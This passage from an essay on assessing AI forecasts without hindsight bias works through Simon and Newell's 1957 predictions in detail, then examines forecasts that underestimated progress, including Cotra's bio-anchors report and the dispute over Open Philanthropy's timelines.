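They would also need the right documents. Books from the Harvard library make up almost 98 per cent of TypewriterLM's training text, and a similar collection for the 1960s would contain little of what Minsky or Simon read. They read conference papers, laboratory memos, progress reports and letters, which were often typed and full of formulas that scanning software handles badly. Each item would need its own date. A filter that relied on the date on the first page would let through the page from a later date in the online copy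 of the Dartmouth proposal.

One model would not be enough, because the evidence changed between forecasts. An assessor would want a model with a cutoff in August 1955 for the Dartmouth proposal, one with a cutoff before Minsky's 1967 book, and one with a cutoff in early 1971 for SHRDLU. The builders would have to train each model to answer questions without help from a modern model, then test it for knowledge of the Lighthill report, expert systems and other later developments.

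A model trained on historical text might still be too weak to judge a technical argument. When Levine and colleagues showed models like talkie some examples of computer programs, the only correct programs the models wrote were one line long or small changes to an example. The team estimates that it could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. For now, an assessor of early AI has to rely on human readers and her own discipline.

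### Check the wording

An assessor's own wording can bring the outcome back into her assessment. *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026) includes a guide for finding passages in news articles that encourage biased thinking. The guide's entry on hindsight bias lists phrases such as "it was always clear that", "anyone could have seen this coming", "it was inevitable" and "they should have known". An assessor can search her draft for these, and for "obviously", "doomed", "naive" and "failed to see". For each one she finds, she should either name someone who made the point at the time or rewrite the sentence.

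| Draft | Fairer version |
|---|---|
| It was always clear that hand-written rules could not cope with ordinary language. | Bar-Hillel argued in 1960 that translation would need something like a universal encyclopedia. In 1971 Winograd thought his approach could resolve such ambiguities. |
| Minsky should have known that success in games would not carry over. | Dreyfus had argued in 1965 that it did not carry over. Minsky gave no reason for disagreeing in the passage containing his forecast. |
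| SHRDLU's methods were doomed. | A researcher in 1971 had good reason to doubt that the methods would extend, but could not have shown that they would not. |

A draft that avoids all these phrases can still mislead. Fettach and De Bie's guide also advises against citing early warnings while ignoring how uncertain people were. To catch this, the assessor can mark each item on her evidence list that the draft mentions, then check whether most of the hopeful ones are unmarked.

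Someone else should also read the draft, because hindsight bias is hard to locate in a text. When two trained annotators applied the guide to 50 articles, they agreed better on which articles contained hindsight bias than they did for any of the other eight biases, but worse on which words expressed it. Language models are a poor substitute for the second reader. Given ten worked examples, six leading models found hindsight bias in an average of 7.5 articles, compared with 11 in the final human assessment, and Claude Opus 4.8 found it in fewer than two.

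## A complete assessment of Simon and Newell's forecasts of 1957

In an address written with Allen Newell, Herbert Simon made four predictions about what computers would do within ten years. He delivered it on 14 November 1957 at the Operations Research Society of America's banquet in Pittsburgh. The predictions are a good case for trying the whole procedure because the two men published their exact words, set a deadline and gave their reasons.

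### What they predicted

The society's journal printed the address early in 1958. Simon and Newell (1958) explained in *Heuristic Problem Solving* that Simon had presented it but the content was joint work, so both are responsible for the predictions even though Simon said "I".

Two online copies of the predictions give different versions of the fourth. *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (Conversable Economist, 2020), a blog post that reprints long extracts, ends it at "qualitative statements". *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* (Sullivan, 1997), a mailing list message, continues with "about the characteristics of computer programs". Most psychological theories in 1957 were already qualitative statements of some kind, so the shortened version was true when Simon made the prediction, and only the longer version predicts a change.

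| Subject | Prediction for the next ten years | Conditions and vague terms |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | A computer will "be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition" | A ban on computers would excuse a miss |
| Mathematics | A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | "Important", and whether the computer must also think of the theorem |
| Music | A computer will compose music "accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value" | Which critics, and how many |
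| Psychology | Most theories will be either computer programs or "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs" | How loosely a theory may refer to programs |

All four predictions have a deadline of November 1967. Simon attached no condition about money or effort, so nobody can excuse a miss by saying that too few people worked on the problem. He gave no probabilities either. He said he was "willing to make" the predictions, which is a little guarded, but he used "will" in every one.

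In the same address, Simon said that "in a visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Muehlhauser notes that Simon set no date for this. The prediction belongs in a separate record, as does his 1960 claim that machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

### The evidence in November 1957

Simon and Newell distinguished algorithms from heuristics. An algorithm is a fixed procedure that always finds the answer, but for many practical problems no known algorithm finishes in a reasonable time. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that often finds an answer quickly and sometimes fails. They argued that people solve most problems with heuristics and that computers had begun to do the same. They based their predictions on a few recent programs and on "the speed with which research in this field is progressing". They had worked on AI continuously only since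 1954, so they were extrapolating from about three years of progress to the next ten.

Simon and Newell's best evidence was the Logic Theorist, a program they had written with Cliff Shaw. Instead of trying every possible proof, it worked backwards from the statement it had to prove, looking for axioms or earlier theorems that implied it. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic, and one of its proofs was shorter than theirs.

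Simon also mentioned a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, a computer that designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, another that played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several programmed with the rudiments of chess. He warned his audience that successful programs of this kind were "still very few".

Arthur Samuel's checkers program was good evidence of progress. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) considered a program that would improve its play by adjusting its own scoring formula, but he did not think the methods proposed so far were very practical. By 1957 Samuel's program learned in roughly this way.

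A shortened evidence list, which includes some items that a careless assessor might use by mistake, looks like this:

| Item | Available from | Position in November 1957 |
|---|---|---|
| Truth tables, a mechanical test for simple logical statements | 1921 | Every logician knew of them |
| De Groot's study of how chess masters choose moves | 1946 | Shannon had described it in English |
| Shannon's analysis of chess | 1950 | Easy to find |
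| Turing's description of a chess algorithm's play as "aimless" | 1953 | Easy to find |
| Logic Theorist | 1956 | Simon and Newell had written it |
| Los Alamos chess program, which used a smaller board without bishops | 1956 | Easy to find |
| Alex Bernstein's chess program at IBM | About 1957, published in 1958 | They could have asked about it |
| Alpha–beta pruning, a shortcut for searching game positions | Late 1950s | Uncertain |
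| Defeat of Simon and Newell's own chess program by a ten-year-old | 1960 | Nobody had it |
| Moore's law, on the growth of computing power | 1965 | Nobody had it |

*Competitions, Controversies, and Computer Chess* is the source of Turing's remark, and adds that he and others had to test their chess algorithms without a working program. Dreyfus made the ten-year-old's victory well known, but that victory came three years too late to count against the forecast.

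### The arithmetic of chess

Shannon's paper is the most important evidence against the chess prediction. He described what he called a type A strategy, in which a program lists every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on to a fixed depth. It then scores each final position, mainly by adding up the values of the pieces, with nine points for a queen, five for a rook, three for a bishop or knight and one for a pawn. It works back from these scores to the present position, assuming that each side always picks its best move.

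A typical chess position offers about 30 legal moves. To look three moves ahead for each side, which is six half-moves, the program has to score

30⁶ = 729,000,000 positions.

Shannon rounded this to a billion. He calculated that a machine would need more than 16 minutes per move even if it could score a position in a millionth of a second, a speed he called very optimistic.

Computers in 1957 were nowhere near that fast. The IBM 704 could do about 40,000 additions a second. If it took only 100 such steps to set up and score a position, the machine could handle 400 positions a second, and one move would take

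729,000,000 ÷ 400 = 1,822,500 seconds,

or three weeks. A player in a serious match has about three minutes. The assumed speed is also generous, since Bernstein's program on the 704 examined around 2,400 final positions in about eight minutes, or five a second.

Simon and Newell could reasonably expect computers to get faster. But even if speeds had doubled every year until 1967, making machines about a thousand times as fast, the program would still have needed half an hour per move. Shannon also thought a program searching to this depth would be a weak player.

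His paper also estimates a far larger number, the 10¹²⁰ variations a program would have to examine to follow every line of play to the end of a 40-move game. It would be unfair to use this number here, because it rules out only perfect chess. A program can beat the world champion without playing perfectly, because the champion makes mistakes too.

### Can selective search avoid the problem?

Simon and Newell proposed using heuristics to consider only the promising moves, as a good player does, rather than searching every move, so the three weeks do not refute them. Shannon had also recommended this approach, which he called type B. He cited an experiment in which Adriaan de Groot asked a chess master to think aloud about a position, and the master considered only 44 positions before choosing a move.

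Selecting a few moves to consider at each turn, instead of considering 30, solves the problem of speed. With seven moves at each turn, six half-moves produce 7⁶ = 117,649 final positions, which the 704 would get through in about five minutes at 400 a second. With five moves at each turn, there are 15,625 positions, which would take 39 seconds.

But the program now has to identify which moves it can safely ignore. Suppose its shortlist includes a good enough move 95 per cent of the time. Over a game of 40 moves, the shortlist will include one every time in only 13 per cent of games (0.95⁴⁰). At 99 per cent, the figure is 67 per cent. A world champion will often punish a single omission that a novice might not.

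Shannon had already explained why such a reliable shortlist would be hard to make. Moves that put a piece in danger look bad but are often very strong. A master also recognises hundreds or perhaps thousands of standard situations, which he can learn from one or two examples, while a programmer would have to define each one exactly, with all its exceptions. Shannon still thought that a type B program would play "a fairly strong game". That was a sensible expectation in 1950, but a fairly strong player is much weaker than a world champion.

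Alpha–beta pruning was a better reason for hope. Suppose a program playing White has found a move that guarantees a score of at least +1, and then finds that Black can answer another move in a way that brings the score down to −7. It can drop the second move without looking at Black's other replies and still choose the same move as a full search. If the program always happens to try the strongest moves first, it can search six half-moves by scoring about 54,000 positions instead of 729 million. The 704 could have done that in under three minutes at 400 positions a second.

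It is unclear whether Simon and Newell knew this in November 1957. *Herbert Simon*, an entry in the online reference work Chessprogramming, lists them among several independent inventors of the method, but dates their chess program no more precisely than the late 1950s. It also quotes McCarthy's remark that the early chess programmers, including Shannon and Bernstein, had not noticed the method. If Simon and Newell understood the full saving by that November, they could have calculated that a machine a thousand times faster might look five moves ahead for each side in about two minutes. Even this estimate assumes an ideal order of moves, and Shannon noted that a champion can sometimes work out a combination 15 or 20 moves deep.

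The evidence supported a prediction that computers would play much better chess by 1967, but not confidence that one would be champion. Shannon had published his analysis seven years before the address, and the best programs could still beat only inexperienced players. A careful reader in 1957 could have put the chance of a computer champion within ten years at 5 to 25 per cent.

### Theorems, music and psychology

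The Logic Theorist's 38 proofs are weaker evidence for the second prediction than they first appear. They are proofs of theorems from the second chapter of *Principia*, which deals with statements built from words such as "not", "or" and "if". Anyone can test whether such a statement is always true with the truth-table method, which Emil Post published in 1921, by trying every combination of true and false for the statement's parts. A statement with four parts has only 16 combinations. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no mechanical test can do the same for the richer logic that mathematicians use.

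Simon could fairly reply that the Logic Theorist did not use truth tables. It searched for proofs by making informed guesses, as people do. But every theorem it proved was already in a book and came from a small, unusually simple part of mathematics. An important new theorem often requires a concept that nobody has yet defined, and the program had no way to invent one. As with SHRDLU's table of blocks, success in a toy domain was a reason for hope but weak evidence of what would happen outside it. It would have been reasonable to give the forecast a 5 to 15 per cent chance of coming true.

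Simon's evidence for the music forecast was weak, but the forecast was easier to fulfil. He reported that the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois composed music, using what he believed was Palestrina's counterpoint, and that one unnamed "competent judge" had told him the results were aesthetically interesting. However, composers had already written down many of the rules of counterpoint, a computer could produce hundreds of pieces for a person to choose from, and critics disagree enough that some might well approve. A reader could have defended a probability anywhere from 25 to 60 per cent, depending on how many critics had to be convinced.

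The psychology prediction had the least support. Simon and his colleagues had only one program, the Logic Theorist, which they were using to predict how people behave when they solve logic problems. Psychologists also study fear, childhood, personality and much else. The prediction also depended on what thousands of psychologists would choose to do. Someone who finished training in 1957 would be in mid-career in 1967, so even a method that worked perfectly would probably not have produced most of the field's theories by then. A probability above 10 per cent is hard to justify.

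### What contemporaries thought

Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, where Newell also worked, objected in the same journal within months. *On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* (Bellman, 1958) began with a "Principle of Optimism" for people who want to be honoured as prophets in their own time: "Never make negative predictions." In *Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) took him to be calling their predictions "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist" and set out to answer each charge.

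Nobody could show in 1958 that the predictions were wrong. The serious point of Bellman's joke is that someone who calls a thing impossible can be embarrassed the next day, whereas someone who promises it within ten years can't be refuted until the ten years are up. An optimistic forecaster therefore risks little at first. Bellman's letter also shows that at least one well-qualified contemporary found the predictions excessive without knowing how they would turn out.

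Bernstein's group, which had done the most to put selective chess into practice, was also more cautious. According to History of Information, an online chronology, the group had written the first complete chess program, which used Shannon's type B strategy and could beat an inexperienced player. In June 1958 Bernstein and his colleague Michael de V. Roberts wrote in *Scientific American* that there were "some glimmerings of ideas" about how to stop a machine from repeating its mistakes, which suggests that they did not expect their program to become champion soon.

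Simon and Newell were not alone in their ambitions, however. In 1950 Shannon had listed machines that could translate languages, orchestrate a melody and perform logical deduction as "possible developments in the immediate future". He called them only possible and gave no date. Simon and Newell went further by predicting specific achievements of a very high standard within ten years.

### How the forecasts turned out

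No computer was close to being chess champion by November 1967. The best program, Mac Hack, played in tournaments that year at the level of an ordinary amateur, so weak play, rather than the rules of competition, kept computers from the title. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ in May 1997, 39 and a half years after the address. In *Re* (Crocker, 1997), a reply to Sullivan on the mailing list, Crocker objected that this did not make Deep Blue world champion, because IBM had tuned it to beat one man and it would probably have failed in the qualifying rounds. His objection could make the date a few years later, but the prediction had already missed its deadline by almost thirty years.

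When the theorem forecast came true depends on what counts as fulfilling it. Sullivan considered two earlier results, the four-colour theorem and the proof that a finite projective plane of order 10 does not exist, but people designed those arguments and used computers to check huge numbers of cases. He thought the closest match was a 1996 proof by a program at Argonne National Laboratory. It settled an algebra problem that Herbert Robbins had posed in the 1930s and that several great mathematicians had tried to solve.

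A reader who doubts that the Robbins result was important enough can choose a later date. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart (The Decoder, May 2026, *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*). In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers whose importance nobody can deny (Understanding AI, November 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). He wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certified it as correct. People had posed both problems, so a reader who insists that the machine must also think of the theorem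 could still say that the prediction has not come true. Otherwise, it came true 29 years late if the Robbins result counts, and 59 years late if only the 2026 proofs do.

The prediction about music is harder to judge. In 1962 Iannis Xenakis, a composer whom many critics admired, used an IBM computer to calculate the notes of his piece *ST/10*, and then turned the output into a score himself. If that counts as a computer writing music, the prediction came true five years before its deadline. If the computer has to be the main author, a better candidate is David Cope's program Experiments in Musical Intelligence, which by the 1990s was writing imitations of Bach that some listeners mistook for real Bach.

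Psychologists did move in the direction Simon and Newell expected. In 1967, the deadline year, Ulric Neisser's textbook *Cognitive Psychology* compared the study of the mind to working out how someone had programmed a computer. But cognitive psychology was one branch of the subject, and computer simulation was still new to social psychology in the late 1980s. Sullivan found the prediction difficult to assess because psychology is so diverse, which is also a good reason to doubt that most psychological theories have ever taken the form Simon and Newell predicted.

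### Simon's later defence

Simon never disowned the predictions. In 1994 he said that only the one about chess was still unfulfilled. After Deep Blue's victory, he argued in *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) that he had been right about chess for the right reasons. The paper presents two views of the match, one by the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan and the other by Simon and Toshinori Munakata.

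Seirawan thought Deep Blue had won through "brute calculating ability", examining 200 million positions a second. Simon and Munakata replied that Deep Blue's speed had only doubled since Kasparov beat it in 1996. After pruning, it considered an average of perhaps four or five moves at each turn, so doubling its speed let it look less than one half-move further ahead. Yet grandmasters saw a marked change in its play, so they concluded that most of the improvement came from better knowledge of chess.

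They make a good case about that one year, and they are right that speed alone was not enough. By their figures, Deep Blue examined about 18 billion positions in three minutes. That is 100 million a second, half of Seirawan's figure. With 30 possible moves at every turn, 18 billion positions would not have covered every line of play even seven half-moves deep.

But the improvement between the two matches does not explain how a computer reached Kasparov's level in the first place. Deep Blue searched about 250,000 times as many positions a second as the 400 assumed for the 704. Much of the reduction from 30 moves to four or five probably came from alpha–beta pruning, which discards only moves that cannot affect the choice and needs no judgement about chess. According to Chessprogramming's *Claude Shannon*, most programmers preferred selective type B programs until the 1970s, when faster machines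 and better algorithms made type A programs stronger. Heuristics helped Deep Blue win, but they needed far more computing power than Simon and Newell's forecast allowed for.

In September 1998 the computer scientist William Rapaport emailed Simon to ask where he had published the chess prediction. Simon answered and added that he regarded all four predictions as "a highly successful exercise in futurology" (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). He wrote that he would make them again in the equivalent position "for the same reasons", and joked that "some people never seem to learn".

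Simon was right to treat his reasons separately from the result. But those reasons have to support the forecast he made, including its deadline. He announced that the four predictions would come true within ten years, then repeated "within ten years" in each one. Without the deadline, the chess prediction would be only that a computer will be champion some day, and Bellman would have had much less reason to attack that.

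### The verdicts

| Forecast | Score by date | Score by reasoning | Defensible chance in 1957 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | False. Came true in 1997, 29 years late | Good grounds for expecting a strong program, poor grounds for a champion | 5–25% |
| Theorem | False. Came true in 1996 or 2026, depending on what counts | Weak: known theorems in a very simple part of logic | 5–15% |
| Music | Disputed. True in 1962 on a loose reading, otherwise decades late | Thin evidence, but an easy target | 25–60% |
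| Psychology | False, and probably still false | Very weak: one program, and no allowance for how slowly a profession changes | 1–10% |

If "will" meant that Simon thought each prediction more likely than not, he and Newell were overconfident about chess, theorems and psychology, and perhaps not about music. All the predictions relied on the assumption that heuristic methods would quickly extend to much harder problems, so the three clear misses are not independent evidence about their judgement. They deserve credit for naming achievements that people could check, and for telling the audience how few working programs they had.

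Anyone who sets these percentages today knows the outcomes, so the ranges may be too low. Some of the verdicts also depend heavily on a single step in the procedure. An assessor who relied on the shortened quotation would mark the psychology prediction as true from the start. One who ignored the word "discover" would have no reason to look beyond 1996 for the theorem. In 2020 Conversable Economist said many of these problems were "evidently harder than they thought". The proofs of 2026 bear on whether computers ever managed the second task, but they don't change the reasoning score, because nobody in 1957 could have used them.

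The verdict on chess depends most on when Simon and Newell understood alpha–beta pruning. A note from before the address showing that they had calculated how much it reduces the search would justify raising the top of the range to perhaps 40 per cent. It would also mean they had a much better argument than the one Simon gave at the banquet.

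## Judge those who expected AI to come slowly

Most of the forecasts examined so far overestimated AI progress. Since 2022, forecasts that underestimated it have become just as easy to mock, and an assessor should treat them the same way. They are harder to judge because AI is still changing quickly, and opinions of old forecasts change with it.

### The same text, a different verdict

In 2013 *AI prediction case study 1* counted the Dartmouth proposal's predictions as very wrong, partly because nobody had completed its tasks. In late 2026 the four tasks stand as follows:

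- *Use language.* Computers do this fluently.
- *Solve problems then reserved for humans.* They solve many kinds, including famous problems in mathematics.
- *Form abstractions and concepts.* The proposal set no test, but a system that proves important new theorems does this in any ordinary sense.
- *Improve themselves.* They do this in part. According to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was advancing AI about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. People still direct the research.

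At least one of the four tasks has clearly been done by now, but the evidence available in 1955 has not changed. Similarly, the median respondent in Michie's 1972 survey expected human-level AI in 2022. For decades that date looked much too early, and now it looks close to right.

Edmund Berkeley's reputation has changed in the same way. His book *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think* came out in 1949, before engineers had finished EDSAC. *You Can and Must Understand Giant Brains Now!* (Montfort, 2007) calls EDSAC the first working stored-program computer. Berkeley knew of machines such as ENIAC, which could multiply 500 pairs of ten-digit numbers a second, and he imagined automatic stenographers, translators and psychiatrists. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Things to Come* (2013), he also described a library machine that could copy any page of any book, and later a home cooking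 machine that ran on program tapes.

In the magazine column *AI*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1988) used Berkeley as an example of expectations that hindsight had shown to be unwarranted. When he reread the column in 2025, two of the three machines existed, the ones that take dictation and translate. He called Berkeley "directionally right" but added that Berkeley had "no real way of knowing if or when" the machines would come. A ten-cent chip now multiplies about 100,000 times as fast as the computers of 1949, and the machines that take dictation and translate are a million times faster than that chip. When Berkeley wrote, nobody had yet stated Moore's law, which might have led Berkeley to expect such speeds.

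Brooks's second opinion is better because it separates how the prediction turned out from the reasons given for it. Fast multiplication was good evidence that machines would take over calculation but poor evidence that they would understand a patient, and this was as true in 1988 as it is today. If Berkeley's reasoning seemed foolish then and seems far-sighted now, the reader is responding to the outcome.

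However, new evidence about the past can justify changing a verdict. In the same column, Brooks claimed that a Stanford professor had predicted in 1962 that people would no longer need to program computers by 1963, because they would talk to neural networks in English. In 2025 he went back to the professor's paper. The professor, Bernard Widrow, had written that people would teach a new type of computer "with the language of men, not with machine language", and separately that he would enlarge his network within a year. Brooks had evidently combined the two claims, and he admitted overstating what Widrow said.

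Widrow also had better evidence than the column suggested. His machine had only 102 adjustable weights, and after eight months his team found that a quarter of them had not been adapting, mostly because of bad soldering. The machine had still learned to make complex distinctions between patterns. This was a reason to think machines could learn despite faulty parts, but not that 1,500 weights would be enough for a conversation.

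### Forecasts that language models overtook

In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest to predict scores on two benchmarks, or fixed sets of test problems. MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and MATH contains problems from school mathematics competitions. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper, reviewed the results in 2023.

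| Benchmark | Best score when the contest began | Forecast for June 2022 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |
| MATH | About 7% | About 13% | 50% |

The forecasters had good reason to expect slow progress on MATH. Its creators had reported that accuracy was rising very slowly as models grew, and that substantial progress would need better algorithms if the trend continued. Steinhardt had expected less progress than the forecasters did, and he thought most of his colleagues expected less than he did.

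The contestants' confidence is harder to defend. They thought a score above 20 per cent was extremely unlikely, although the benchmark was only months old and so had no long record of progress. A forecast of 13 per cent with a wide range would have been reasonable. We can make this criticism without knowing that the eventual score was 50 per cent. The two misses are not independent, since both depended on how quickly language models improved.

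Steinhardt learned from the first surprise and did better the following year. For July 2023, the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, meaning he had given a 41 per cent chance to a result that low or lower. The MMLU result fell at the 66th percentile.

Other experts were still too cautious. In a survey taken a few months before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, they expected AI to take years to be able to write a high-school history essay. In a 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on other questions) predicted that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost only $100–180 million. Cotra expected one to cost over a billion dollars by 2025. A reader of the blog found that the tournament's experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after discussion with the superforecasters, which the final figures alone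 don't show.

For some researchers, interviews are the only record of their surprise. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter recalled in 2023 that he had expected to wait hundreds of years for anything remotely like a human mind. Hindsight bias would shift such a memory towards what actually happened, so his admission is more credible than a memory of having expected it.

### Forecasts for 2025

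Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI and sometimes underestimate it. Epoch AI, a research group, found both kinds of error when it reviewed predictions for 2025 that 421 people had registered in a survey.

| Question | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
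| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted too little for revenue and cybersecurity and too much for software and public opinion, so someone who remembered only the first two forecasts would call them timid, and someone who remembered only the last two would call them excitable. Most were new to AI, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, yet their revenue forecast was only a little over half the actual figure.

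Part of that error came from the survey, which gave them a revenue figure from August 2024. By the end of December, the figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. The outdated figure therefore explains some of the shortfall, but not most of it. An assessor who assumed the forecasters had the December figure would blame them for too much.

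Cotra came third in this contest. Five years earlier, she had written the forecast that people now cite most often as an example of expecting AI too late.

### What Open Philanthropy published

Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked, was a major funder of research on AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2025), a founder of MIRI, accused it in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* of reaching bad timelines through invalid reasoning and letting those beliefs control its grants. He asked people to show him where he was wrong.

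His main example was Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), which estimated when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with an effect at least as great as the Industrial Revolution's. The table compares her estimate with others that the organisation or its staff published. Some rows concern transformative AI and others artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term close to human-level AI, so the dates are only roughly comparable.

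| Date | Forecaster | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Holden Karnofsky, then head of its AI risk work | More than 10% before 2036 |
| September 2020 | Cotra | 50% by about 2050 |
| 2021 | Tom Davidson, using historical analogies | About 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100 |
| By November 2021 | Karnofsky | At least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 |
| 2022, before ChatGPT | Cotra, revised | 50% by about 2040 |
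| Early 2023 | Davidson, using a revised version of Cotra's model | 50% by about 2043 |

Yudkowsky was roughly right about Open Philanthropy's beliefs in 2020. In the replies to his post, a researcher with some inside knowledge agreed that a median of about thirty years was a fair summary. But Cotra had called her numbers "very much in flux" in her covering note, and had said that the report was not yet an institutional view. Open Philanthropy also published Davidson's lower estimate as a separate approach to the question, with a range of 1 to 18 per cent for 2036.

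The claim about grants is weaker. Another commenter cited Karnofsky's 2016 post, in which he called the chance of AI before 2036 an important reason for giving the subject such priority. Several people replied that the organisation paid special attention to early dates because it was more likely to make a difference if AI came soon. Yudkowsky did not accept this as an excuse, and compared it to an expert on a sinking ship announcing a 10 per cent chance of sinking next week while others are trying to fill the lifeboats.

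Karnofsky answered that a poor prediction does not prove a poor decision. He thought a 10 to 50 per cent chance by 2036 was more than enough to justify urgent work. The distinction is sound, though it does not show that the grants were good.

### Was Cotra's estimate badly arrived at?

Cotra compared the computation needed to train transformative AI with the computation people could afford. She estimated the first from several biological comparisons, or "anchors", such as the computing power of a human brain, and averaged the results. Better algorithms reduce the amount needed, while cheaper chips and bigger budgets increase the amount available. If these changes together multiply effective computation by g each year, then

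years to wait = log₁₀(amount needed ÷ amount available) ÷ log₁₀(g).

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Scott Alexander compared Cotra's inputs with later data. She had been fairly close on spending and chip prices. Her main error was expecting algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30 per cent a year, when it tripled each year. Together, her estimates implied total growth of about 3.6 times a year.

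We can use her written reasons to divide this error into two parts. Her main source had found that the computation needed for one image-recognition task halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year. She assumed slower halving, mostly every two to three years. Suppose the gap to close is a factor of 10¹², and everything except algorithms grows as she assumed.

| Yearly gain from better algorithms | Total yearly growth | Years to wait |
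|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times, as Cotra assumed | 3.6 times | 22 |
| 1.7 times, as her main source found | 4.7 times | 18 |
| 3 times, as later data showed | 8.3 times | 13 |

Her decision to slow down the published rate accounts for about four of the nine years between the first row and the last. The other five come from later research, which she did not have, showing that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like hers. This calculation is only illustrative, because growth in her model was not constant.

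She gave two reasons for the slower rate. Researchers could work directly on an image benchmark but could not yet measure progress on transformative AI, and transformative AI might require advances in several separate areas. Both reasons were sensible, but she also wrote that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. A reader in 2020 could have objected that she should have researched such an uncertain number more or given it a much wider range.

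At least one did. A blogger called Nostalgebraist quoted her admission and complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things. Marius Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data, argued that the model understated the uncertainty because it treated important inputs as single values. Daniel Kokotajlo recalls changing the inputs in her spreadsheet to ones he thought more accurate and getting a median of around 2030. Yudkowsky thinks this shows that people choose inputs to suit their intuitions, but Kokotajlo says that using the model changed his intuitions.

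A later criticism could also have been made without knowing the outcome. David Schneider-Joseph, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, pointed out that Cotra judged how far algorithms lagged behind the brain partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys, solar panels with leaves, and the like. These comparisons had little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020, and better learning algorithms would not have changed them.

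### Arguments that rest on the outcome

Both sides in the dispute also appealed to how things had turned out. Yudkowsky called his 2021 critique of Cotra "clearly correct in retrospect", while one of the organisation's defenders said it "looks great in retrospect". *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* says more explicitly that "the proof of a forecast is in whether it was correct", and that Cotra was wrong and Yudkowsky right.

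The same essay contains a better argument. One of Cotra's anchors was all the computation that animal brains performed during evolution, most of it in nematode worms. The essay argues that a method which produces such an anchor gives us reason to distrust its other results. Alexander had already argued in his article that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out and that removing them barely changes the date. His argument defends the date better than the method because, as he admits, the anchors could have cancelled out by luck. The worm anchor was public in 2020, so this dispute does not depend on later events.

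Yudkowsky's 2021 critique needs the same care. He distrusted the anchors and expected researchers to discover new methods that would make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander thinks no such change has occurred, while Alexander's critic thinks models that compute for longer before answering are such a change. Yudkowsky's more general argument was good whichever of them is right. AI could arrive before 2050 either because existing methods worked quickly or because someone found better ones, and a model based only on existing methods left out the second possibility.

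It is also too early to judge by the outcome, as these writers do. Cotra defined transformative AI as something that would speed up economic growth about tenfold, and that has not happened. Her date now looks much too late to most people who follow the subject, but they are comparing it with newer forecasts. She gave transformative AI about a 15 per cent chance of arriving by 2036. If it does arrive by then, someone who gave it 40 per cent will have done better, but the likelihood ratio of about 2.7 is only modest evidence that they reason better than she does.

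One commenter tried to score Yudkowsky too. In 2017 Yudkowsky made a not very serious bet, at even odds, that AI would kill everyone by 2030, and in December 2022 he wrote that a child conceived then "may have a fair chance" of reaching kindergarten. The commenter inferred a median of 2028 to 2030 from these remarks. Yudkowsky replied that he had mainly been saying that nobody knew. His remarks did imply early dates, but they are so vague that a grader has to supply the probabilities herself, as with Minsky.

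Yudkowsky's charge is therefore partly fair. Cotra's date depended heavily on a number she had barely researched, and her range was too narrow to reflect that. But she disclosed the weakness, and much of the error came from facts that appeared later, so "obviously wrong at the time" is too strong.

### What Matthews could have known in 2015

Dylan Matthews judges his younger self more harshly than most outsiders would. He says he dismissed AI risk in 2015 by relying on two rules of thumb. The first was that if the danger were real, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for it. The second was that arguments that depended on many imaginative leaps were not worth much.

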